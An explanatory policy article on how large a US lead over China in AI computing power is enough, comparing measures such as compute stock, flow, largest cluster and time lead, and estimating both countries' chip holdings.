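# How large a lead in AI computing power is enough: fixed margins, ratios and the problem of measurement

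## What a compute lead is and why its size is disputed

A compute lead is how much more computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) one country or company has than a rival. "Compute" refers both to the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models and to the arithmetic those chips perform. The phrase "compute lead" is used mostly about the United States and China. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and it needs a way to judge whether the lead it is protecting is large enough.

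Few people deny that the lead exists. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim thinks the United States is clearly ahead on most metrics, as Ostrovsky reports in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (2026). People disagree about the size of the lead, partly because China keeps building, so a lead that looks comfortable this year may not look so next year. But much of the disagreement arises because people quote figures for different quantities as though they were the same.

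### Training compute, chips and clusters

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. A developer trains a network by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. This process consists of additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimates that this run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

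The speed of a chip has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP/s, or operations per second. To get from speed to training compute one multiplies:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed the chips actually reach

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, supply about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 14 times as much.

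A developer short of fast chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more chips or training for longer. The think tank IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33% and better chips for only about 27%. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organisation RAND, estimates that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. The larger cluster, however, would use more energy and be harder to engineer.

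An AI chip is a processor built to do very many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese line. A cluster is a group of AI chips that works as a single system. Developers usually build a cluster inside one large data centre, because sending data between distant chips takes longer.

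Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be meaningful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (8 bits is a coarse number format that suits much AI work) and divides it by the H100's figure. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is handy but a little crude, because it ignores memory and how quickly chips pass data to one another, which both matter when a finished model is serving users. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

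More training compute has tended to give more capable models. The extra operations let a developer train a network with more adjustable numbers on more data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies for the claim that general performance improves predictably as compute increases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Ostrovsky that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

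AI capability also depends on things other than compute. Researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as their predecessors had. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems do impressive things with very little compute. And Chinese language models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, despite years of chip controls. Heim suspects the gap is small partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Compute is a decent proxy for capability, but a lead in compute is only an approximate measure of a lead in capability.

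### Stock, flow and the largest run

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10. It matters a great deal what the units measure.

A compute lead may be a lead in compute stock, which is all the AI chips an actor has in working order at a given date, weighted by performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million in use by OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips from cloud companies, so a table of owners would list the same chips under Microsoft or Oracle.

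The units may instead measure compute flow, the performance-weighted chips an actor adds in a given period, usually a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, which is roughly 2.5 times a year. If each year's additions are 2.5 times those of the year before, the latest year accounts for about 60% of all capacity ever added (1 − 1/2.5). A newcomer who starts with no chips and matches the purchases of a leader growing at this rate for one year would therefore end the year with about 60% of the leader's stock. A head start in chips wears off quickly, and a leader who tracks only the stock will be late to notice.

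The largest single training run is another quantity, and the one people most often mistake for a developer's total compute. No developer puts all its chips into one model. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and training. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, not final training runs. So if the leader in the toy example spends 5 of its 100 units on its biggest run, the rival can match that run with half of its 10.

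RAND compares this to manufacturing. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many, supply a large market, or try several designs at once. On this view, how much AI work each economy can run is a better measure of who is ahead than whether the two countries' best models are at parity. The commentary describes AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on the chips available. It also forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025, which looks premature, since in January 2026 Ostrovsky still credited the United States with the most capable language models. The argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because a country can have a best model near parity and still be far behind in everything else it does with compute.

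The size of the lead depends on which quantity is measured, even when one organisation does all the counting. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about fourteen to one. The second ratio bears on how large a training run one cluster could handle. Epoch AI calculates from its list of data centres that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

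### Four ways to state a lead

Even with the quantity settled, the same pair of numbers yields different leads. Take 100 against 10 again.

The simplest way to state a compute lead is as a fixed margin. If the leader has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 10, the leader is 90 units ahead and can aim to stay 90 units ahead however large the two sides become. The same lead can be stated as a ratio of 10 to 1. If both sides double their computing power in a year, to 200 and 20 units, the margin doubles but the ratio stays the same, so one official could correctly report that the lead is growing and another that it is flat. A promise to stay 90 units ahead would also still hold if the leader had 1,000 units and the rival 910, which a promise to keep a 10-to-1 ratio would rule out.

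A time lead is the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's current level. It depends on how fast the rival's compute grows, which the toy numbers don't specify. If the rival doubles its compute every year, it gets from 10 to 100 in about 40 months, and if it doubles every six months, it needs about 20. The seven-month lag of Chinese models is also a lead stated in time, but it measures what the models can do, so it can't be read as a lag in chips.

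The fourth form, the pegged threshold, limits what the leader sells instead of describing a distance between the two sides. The leader lets the rival buy up to the level of what the rival can already produce, and raises the limit as the rival's own industry improves. The reasoning is that such sales give the rival little it could not make itself. The limit depends on how many of the rival's 10 units came from its own factories, not on the leader's 100 units. Neither the margin nor the ratio requires knowing how many units the rival made itself.

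### Who could set the standard, and why they reach for chips

A government can set the size of a compute lead through export licences, whether or not its officials think of licensing that way, because each licence adds to the rival's supply of chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy on certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. It had previously applied a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant it. It now reviews applications case by case if exporters meet certain conditions. These include certifying that enough supply remains in the United States and having a third party there test the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS also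 asks applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries.

A developer can write a standard into its safety policy, for instance by promising to withhold a risky model as long as no competitor is within a stated distance. Two states could also agree by treaty on a maximum gap between their computing totals, or on a ceiling for both. Sastry and colleagues deliberately use the word "policymaker" broadly to include company decision-makers and coalitions of governments.

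All of them would be likely to act on chips, because chips are physical objects and no one else can use a chip while one user is computing on it. Whoever holds the hardware can disconnect an unwanted user. Algorithms are harder to control, because once a researcher has published one, anyone can easily copy it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is also harder to control, because skill is hard to measure and people have rights that properly limit what a state may do to stop them working where they like.

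The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, but a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of them. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds those. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips use. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect the world's supply, and a rival that wants to replace them has to master several of the hardest manufacturing processes. Sastry and colleagues note that the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

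Restricting access to computing power is still not easy. Smugglers move chips across borders, and a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without importing anything. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites a think-tank report estimating that such remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute. On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring foreign owners of Nvidia hardware to get a licence before leasing significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement.

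Sastry and colleagues' claim that compute is easy to quantify holds for the owner, who can count the chips and read their specifications. An outsider has to work from company accounts, press reports and power bills. Epoch AI can place Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 only between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, even though DeepMind is an American laboratory inside a listed company. Renting also complicates the count, because a rented chip could be included in its owner's total or its user's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* assigns chips to the companies that buy them, so a Chinese firm's rented capacity in Malaysia does not appear under China.

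People who want a lead also differ on what they want it for. Heim told Ostrovsky that there are many interpretations of what the two countries are racing towards, such as deploying AI across the economy, building robots or creating human-like general intelligence. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute might be close behind in one of these and far behind in another. Anyone who calls a lead sufficient therefore needs to say what it is sufficient for, how it is measured, and in what form it is stated, such as a fixed margin or a ratio.

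## What the lead is for, and which compute then counts

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, repeatedly heard that the United States should tighten its export controls to get further ahead of China, and that only then could it comfortably slow its own AI development. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian infers from the proposed policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

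Officials can't tell from that answer when to stop, partly because people often don't say what the lead is for. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes US policy to the fear that a rival might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, and use it "to gain unspecified advantages". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* treats the American compute advantage as decisive only "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

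People who name a purpose for the lead mostly want one of four things: to keep the rival from training an equally good model, to run more AI than the rival, to gain time, or to have a military advantage. The lead in the earlier example, 100 units of compute against 10, may be ample for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

### Keeping the rival from training a frontier model

For this purpose, the compute that counts is in the largest cluster the rival can use for a single training run. Its other chips matter only if it can move them into that cluster.

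In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that "national compute totals are not what matter". He focused on whether China could bring together enough chips for at least one of its laboratories to match the Americans. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country with a few hundred warheads can deter one with thousands. China, he argued, similarly needs a critical mass of compute rather than parity.

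By his figures, China had already reached critical mass. It had access to enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips at xAI's site in Memphis. He thought it might keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. He expected the Chinese government to do this by pooling the country's computing power. In 2022 the government launched a national network to share computing power like electricity on a grid, and it planned to put 60% of the capacity in designated hub areas.

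Harithas still supports export controls, because the critical mass keeps growing. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips to train, and he cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. A government can gather 100,000 chips by combining smuggled chips, the weaker versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and Huawei's own output, but he doubts that it could gather millions this way. On this view, the controls have little effect now but will have a large one later, so it is too early to judge them by this year's Chinese models.

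In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment and figures for Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Huawei is running about 113,000 Ascend chips at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites. By chip count, China now has a site of the size Harithas had in mind. But the chips are weaker than Nvidia's and come to only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2, which has fourteen times its capacity, until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

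Harithas could reply that China has the chips but has spread them out. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and only about 11% of them had gone to Horinger. Together they would equal some 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2. Without adding imported chips, Beijing could get that close only by taking the country's best domestic chip away from every other user. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a Chinese site that matched today's Colossus 2 in two years would have about a tenth of the record capacity by then. So far the evidence fits Harithas's long-run argument better than his near-term one.

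A rival can also get around a limit on its clusters by using one abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. The relevant measure is therefore the largest cluster a Chinese developer can use anywhere. Even a firm limit on that would not rule out a close second-best model, because distillation can bring a developer near the frontier with a smaller training run.

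### Running more AI than the rival

For this purpose, total compute stock is what counts. Lennart Heim argues this in his commentary for RAND, where he likens a country short of compute to a firm that can make one flagship product but not many.

Suppose a frontier run takes 5 units. The leader can do five runs and keep 75 units for experiments and users. The rival can do one and have 5 units left, enough for a second developer's run or for users, but not both. Heim expects a small total amount of compute to limit how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

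He also expects the disadvantage to grow, because a country with more capacity spreads its fixed costs over more output and can spend the savings on experiments and more AI. It can also sell AI services abroad, which a country short of chips will struggle to do. Qian gives some support for the point about experiments, saying that researchers at Chinese laboratories have less freedom to try new ideas because compute is scarce, which makes it harder to recruit people who now work in the United States. Spending plans suggest that the gap in compute stocks will last. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in a single year.

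Heim puts the American advantage at roughly ten times China's capacity, although the chart beside his text gives the two countries 77% and 12%, a ratio closer to six. The discrepancy does little harm to his argument, because the number of "virtual employees" a country can run rises in proportion to its compute. No particular ratio is special here, whereas a limit on training has a threshold below which the rival can't do the run at all. Anyone who wants a lead for this purpose has to choose the ratio on other grounds, such as the share of the world market they hope to serve.

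More computing capacity doesn't guarantee more use of AI. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that it would. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he points out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic providers. The ratio of computing stocks understates the American lead in putting AI to work if Ding is right, and overstates it if Anthropic's worry is justified.

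### Gaining time to slow down or negotiate

A developer needs a time lead if it wants to delay its next model, for instance to test it for longer, without letting a rival overtake it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down by at most their lead over China. A longer delay would let the Chinese projects, which have not slowed down, pull ahead.

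The present lead would not allow much delay. The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may reach nine months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, saw a lead of six to nine months as a reason to move quickly, because he thinks every month counts.

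Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects transformative AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year.

In the first version, the US government has closed off the routes Chinese developers use to obtain American chips and copy American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks democracies would use that time to set the rules for frontier AI and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. It also expects a lead of that size to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. The company says it supports talks on AI safety and thinks they would go best from this position.

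In the second version, the loopholes have stayed open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing quickly adopts them in its economy and armed forces, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through lower-cost markets abroad. Anthropic argues that a race this close would also push companies on both sides to release models before testing them carefully and make governments reluctant to regulate.

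The first version requires several things to go right. Enforcement has to work against smugglers, foreign data centres and distillation at once. China's own chip industry has to stay behind; Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. More compute has to lead to better algorithms, so that Chinese researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips through ingenuity. And the next two years have to be the decisive ones.

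Ding is scornful of predictions that AGI is near, writing in ChinAI that he has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has consistently heard that AGI was two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of national power, chip controls have smaller benefits and greater drawbacks, since the controls may push China to build its own high-end chips sooner. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He argues that tighter controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic hopes for, especially if the two countries later want to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement.

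Another difficulty with a lead intended for slowing down is that it can be used only once. If American developers pause for 12 months while Chinese developers carry on, a 12-month lead disappears, along with the deterrence and leverage it provided. In Anthropic's first scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so it serves more as a source of influence than as a reserve for a pause. Anyone who wants both influence and a pause needs a lead as long as the pause plus whatever lead they want left afterwards. For example, pausing for six months and still being six months ahead requires a 12-month lead, nearly twice the one 80,000 Hours reports.

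Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. In its first scenario, Chinese companies do not compete for the world market outside a narrow group of autocracies, which would leave more customers to Anthropic and a few other American firms. It also supports legislation to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and it sees itself as a victim of them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls. Ding adds that many of the people best equipped to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. None of this shows that the argument is wrong,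 but the figure of 12 to 24 months is best read as an advocate's estimate because Anthropic offers no calculation for it.

### Military advantage and deterrence

Some people want the lead to limit what AI can do for the rival's armed forces. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank that defends export controls, says their purpose is to keep American AI out of the hands of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It expects the controls only to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress, not to stop it altogether. That leaves open whether a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has enough for the military uses that matter.

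For many of them it probably does, because a government can give its army priority. If the leader's armed forces use 2 of its 100 units of compute and the rival's use 4 of its 10, the rival's army has twice as much compute, even though the leader has ten times as much nationally. Anthropic reports that the PLA already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Once an army has enough compute to coordinate a swarm, the size of the other side's data centres makes little difference to the swarm.

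Other uses keep benefiting from extra compute. An army can run thousands of copies of a model that searches for weaknesses in software, and the more copies it runs, the more code it can check. Research on new materials or chips benefits in much the same way. In these areas, having a tenth of the leader's compute is a real handicap, provided the leader uses its surplus for such work.

How large a lead is enough for deterrence depends on one's theory of deterrence. Anthropic expects an "overwhelming" American advantage to deter aggression. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) connects this view with the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a much stronger side need not fight and a weaker one would be foolish to try. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a side that can do enough damage deters a stronger one whatever the ratio between them. Harithas used the nuclear comparison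 for training runs, but it fits military uses at least as well. If AI-assisted attacks on power grids and communications ever become destructive enough to deter, a rival may still have a deterrent against a side with ten times its compute.

The military value of a model lead also depends on how quickly armies adopt new models. Anthropic claims that within weeks a government could deploy a new capability in autonomous targeting or in finding software flaws. Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same course, a 12-month model lead will hardly affect military power. Ding allows that AI might depart from this pattern if it speeds up its own development and spread. Anthropic's claim looks strongest for software. With access to the company's Mythos Preview model, the developers of the Firefox web browser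 fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's slower timescale is more plausible for drones and logistics, which need hardware, training and new routines.

### Whether a short lead is worth its cost

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country should drop safety rules to develop AI faster than its rival, then fix the resulting problems after it has won. He writes that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He disputes all three conditions, but the first bears most directly on how large a lead is enough.

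Abiri's evidence is that American advantages disappeared within months. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This happened although the United States had about ten times China's compute and more than ten times its private investment in AI. Abiri attributes it to quickly falling costs, published research, leaked secrets and researchers who change jobs. The risks don't fade in the same way, because no one can recall a dangerous model that has escaped control or spread around the world, so states that race are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

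The convergence Abiri measured has not ended in parity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argued instead that the gap should widen as chip controls increasingly hindered China. Qian cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, as consistently showing that China is nowhere close to catching up. Abiri underestimated how long a modest gap could persist. But a lead of six to nine months is still short, and his question about what it is worth still applies.

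The best reply accepts that the lead is short and looks for benefits that outlast it. Abiri himself allows that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. Firefox is a small example of the security benefit. A fixed security hole stays fixed after the rival gets an equally good model, so a few months in which only selected partners had Mythos Preview could leave a lasting benefit. Ding is more cautious about the Firefox case because it also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly hardened.

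This reply works for a lead that comes from denying chips to the rival, because nobody has to drop a safety rule to get it. Anthropic's proposals mostly seek this kind of lead. The reply works badly for a lead won by cutting tests, since the developer then runs the risk it wanted the time to reduce. In either case, someone has to use the months gained for repairs or caution. Qian fears that the moment to do so will never come, and that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

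Naming the aim at least settles which quantity to watch and what kind of standard to write:

| Aim | Compute that counts | Natural form of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rival from training a frontier model | The largest cluster its developers can use, at home or abroad | A ceiling on that cluster, set below what a frontier run needs and rising with it |
| Run more AI, for more users and more research | The compute stock on each side | A compute ratio of stocks, with no natural threshold |
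| Gain time to slow down or negotiate | The compute that keeps the rival's models behind, read as a time lead | Months: the planned delay plus the lead to keep afterwards |
| Military advantage or deterrence | Compute available to the armed forces, compared with what each use needs | An absolute ceiling where a fixed amount is enough; a ratio where more copies help |

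## Counting the chips on both sides

To compare two countries' compute, an analyst rates each type of chip with a single number, adds up the ratings of all the chips each country has, and divides one total by the other. But a single number leaves out a lot about a chip, and part of China's supply is hard to count because it passes through smugglers and foreign data centres that publish no accounts. Published estimates of the American lead range from 3 to 1 to 49 to 1, mostly because analysts made different choices in these steps.

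### One number per chip

US export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the formula:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers used

If a chip supports several number formats, one repeats the calculation for each and takes the highest result. The calculation must use the "dense" peak speed, which excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

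Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same answer. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is less tidy. The B300, its flagship, performs 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, a format in which the H200 can't calculate at all. How many H200s a B300 is worth depends on the comparison:

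| Basis of comparison | B300 | H200 | One B300 in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second at 8 bits | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.5 |
| TPP | 60,000 | 15,832 | 3.8 |
| Trillions of operations per second in each chip's fastest format | 15,000 | 1,979 | 7.6 |

The right row depends on whether developers can use 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process but cause more rounding errors. IFP's industry contacts knew of no company using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed for training at the end of 2025. Some developers stored finished models in 4-bit form, but an H200 can do that too and then do the arithmetic in 8 bits, which captures much of the benefit.

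The choice of format greatly affects national totals. IFP estimates that if no American chips reached China, the United States would get 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, counting at 8 bits, or 49 times as much if American developers could fully use 4 bits. IFP assumes that about 70% of American output could use the 4-bit speed and would then run three times as fast. This multiplies the American total by 0.3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, and 21 × 2.4 is about 50, close to IFP's figure of 49. China's total stays the same because IFP assumed that Huawei's chips had no 4-bit mode.

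That last assumption is now out of date. In a more recent study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, performs 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and twice as many at 4 bits. Chinese developers could therefore gain from shorter numbers too.

CSIS calculated that five American laboratories had roughly 30 times the capacity China planned for its national computing network, but it assumed each H100 performs 4,000 trillion operations a second. That is about twice the dense 8-bit figure and apparently includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Using the dense figure would halve the ratio. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, warn of a similar mistake in comparisons over time. Measuring old chips at 16 bits and new ones at 4 gives a rate of progress nearly twice the one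 they found.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip serving users spends much of its time fetching the model from memory. For that work, memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can move in and out of memory each second, often matters more. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. But its memory is so fast that Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for running finished models. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor, and therefore the same TPP, but one has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the other has 4.

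Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and to get 9 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte. An official comparing that year's production would therefore report a lead of 11 to 1 if they counted memory, but about 100 to 1 if they counted TPP.

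Large models need many chips working together, so the links between chips also matter. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei's newest links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack.

Developers often describe the software for Huawei's chips as unstable and poorly documented. By specification, the Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's 16-bit speed, but in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. IFP adds that malfunctions get worse in larger clusters, so a chip that does well on its own may contribute less to a big training run.

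Giving memory more weight would raise China's total, because Chinese companies own so many H20s, but allowing for software would lower it. The H100-equivalent has the same weaknesses as TPP, so a 20% difference between two totals is little more than the error in the unit.

### What American companies make and own

The American side is easier to count because the main sellers publish accounts. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) starts from Nvidia's projected data-centre compute revenue of $154.7 billion for the financial year ending in January 2026. At an average price of about $46,000 for a Blackwell chip, and with older chips making up a fifth of sales, that revenue represents about 3 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s. Nvidia used 63% of TSMC's capacity in a packaging step that virtually all American AI chips need. Dividing Nvidia's total by 0.63 gives a 2025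 estimate of 3.67 million B300-equivalents, or 13.9 million H100-equivalents, for all American designers.

IFP forecast 6.89 million B300-equivalents for 2026, which now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents that year, whereas IFP's forecast implies about 16 million.

These figures describe production by American firms, and some of the chips go abroad. IFP assumes that American buyers take three-quarters of the chips not sold to China and that partner countries take the rest. For the stock of chips, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, uses Epoch AI's data to put sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 72% are in the United States, which would make the American stock about 14.4 million at the end of 2025. It also estimates that five companies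 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, nearly as much as the American stock.

### China's stock, source by source

China gets its compute by several routes, so its stock is a sum:

stock = Chinese-made chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips owned or rented abroad − chips no longer working

Zakaria estimated everything except the last item. His figures, in H100-equivalents, are:

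| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips available abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends of the four estimates to the sum of their high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is too wide.

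Nick Corvino wrote the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* as a check, without seeing Zakaria's number. He estimated how much compute China's developers would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino admits that he guessed a good deal and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader pointed Zakaria to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured at 16-bit precision, or 800,000 if they used 8-bit.

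#### Huawei's output

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count, and estimates of its production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations paper, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave a range of 300,000 to 400,000. The Decoder reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000.

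Part of the disagreement may come from what people count. A 910C contains several stacks of high-bandwidth memory and two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Huawei had plenty of dies because TSMC had made about 2.9 million for it despite the export controls, but memory was scarcer. McGuire cites a different SemiAnalysis estimate, of as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of the memory shortage. Since 1.5 million dies are enough for 750,000 910Cs, the high and low figures may differ partly because of different views of how much foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled.

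Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, many of them using stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. The Commerce Department's figure looks too low as a measure of what Chinese buyers received, even if it was a fair guess at what China could make on its own.

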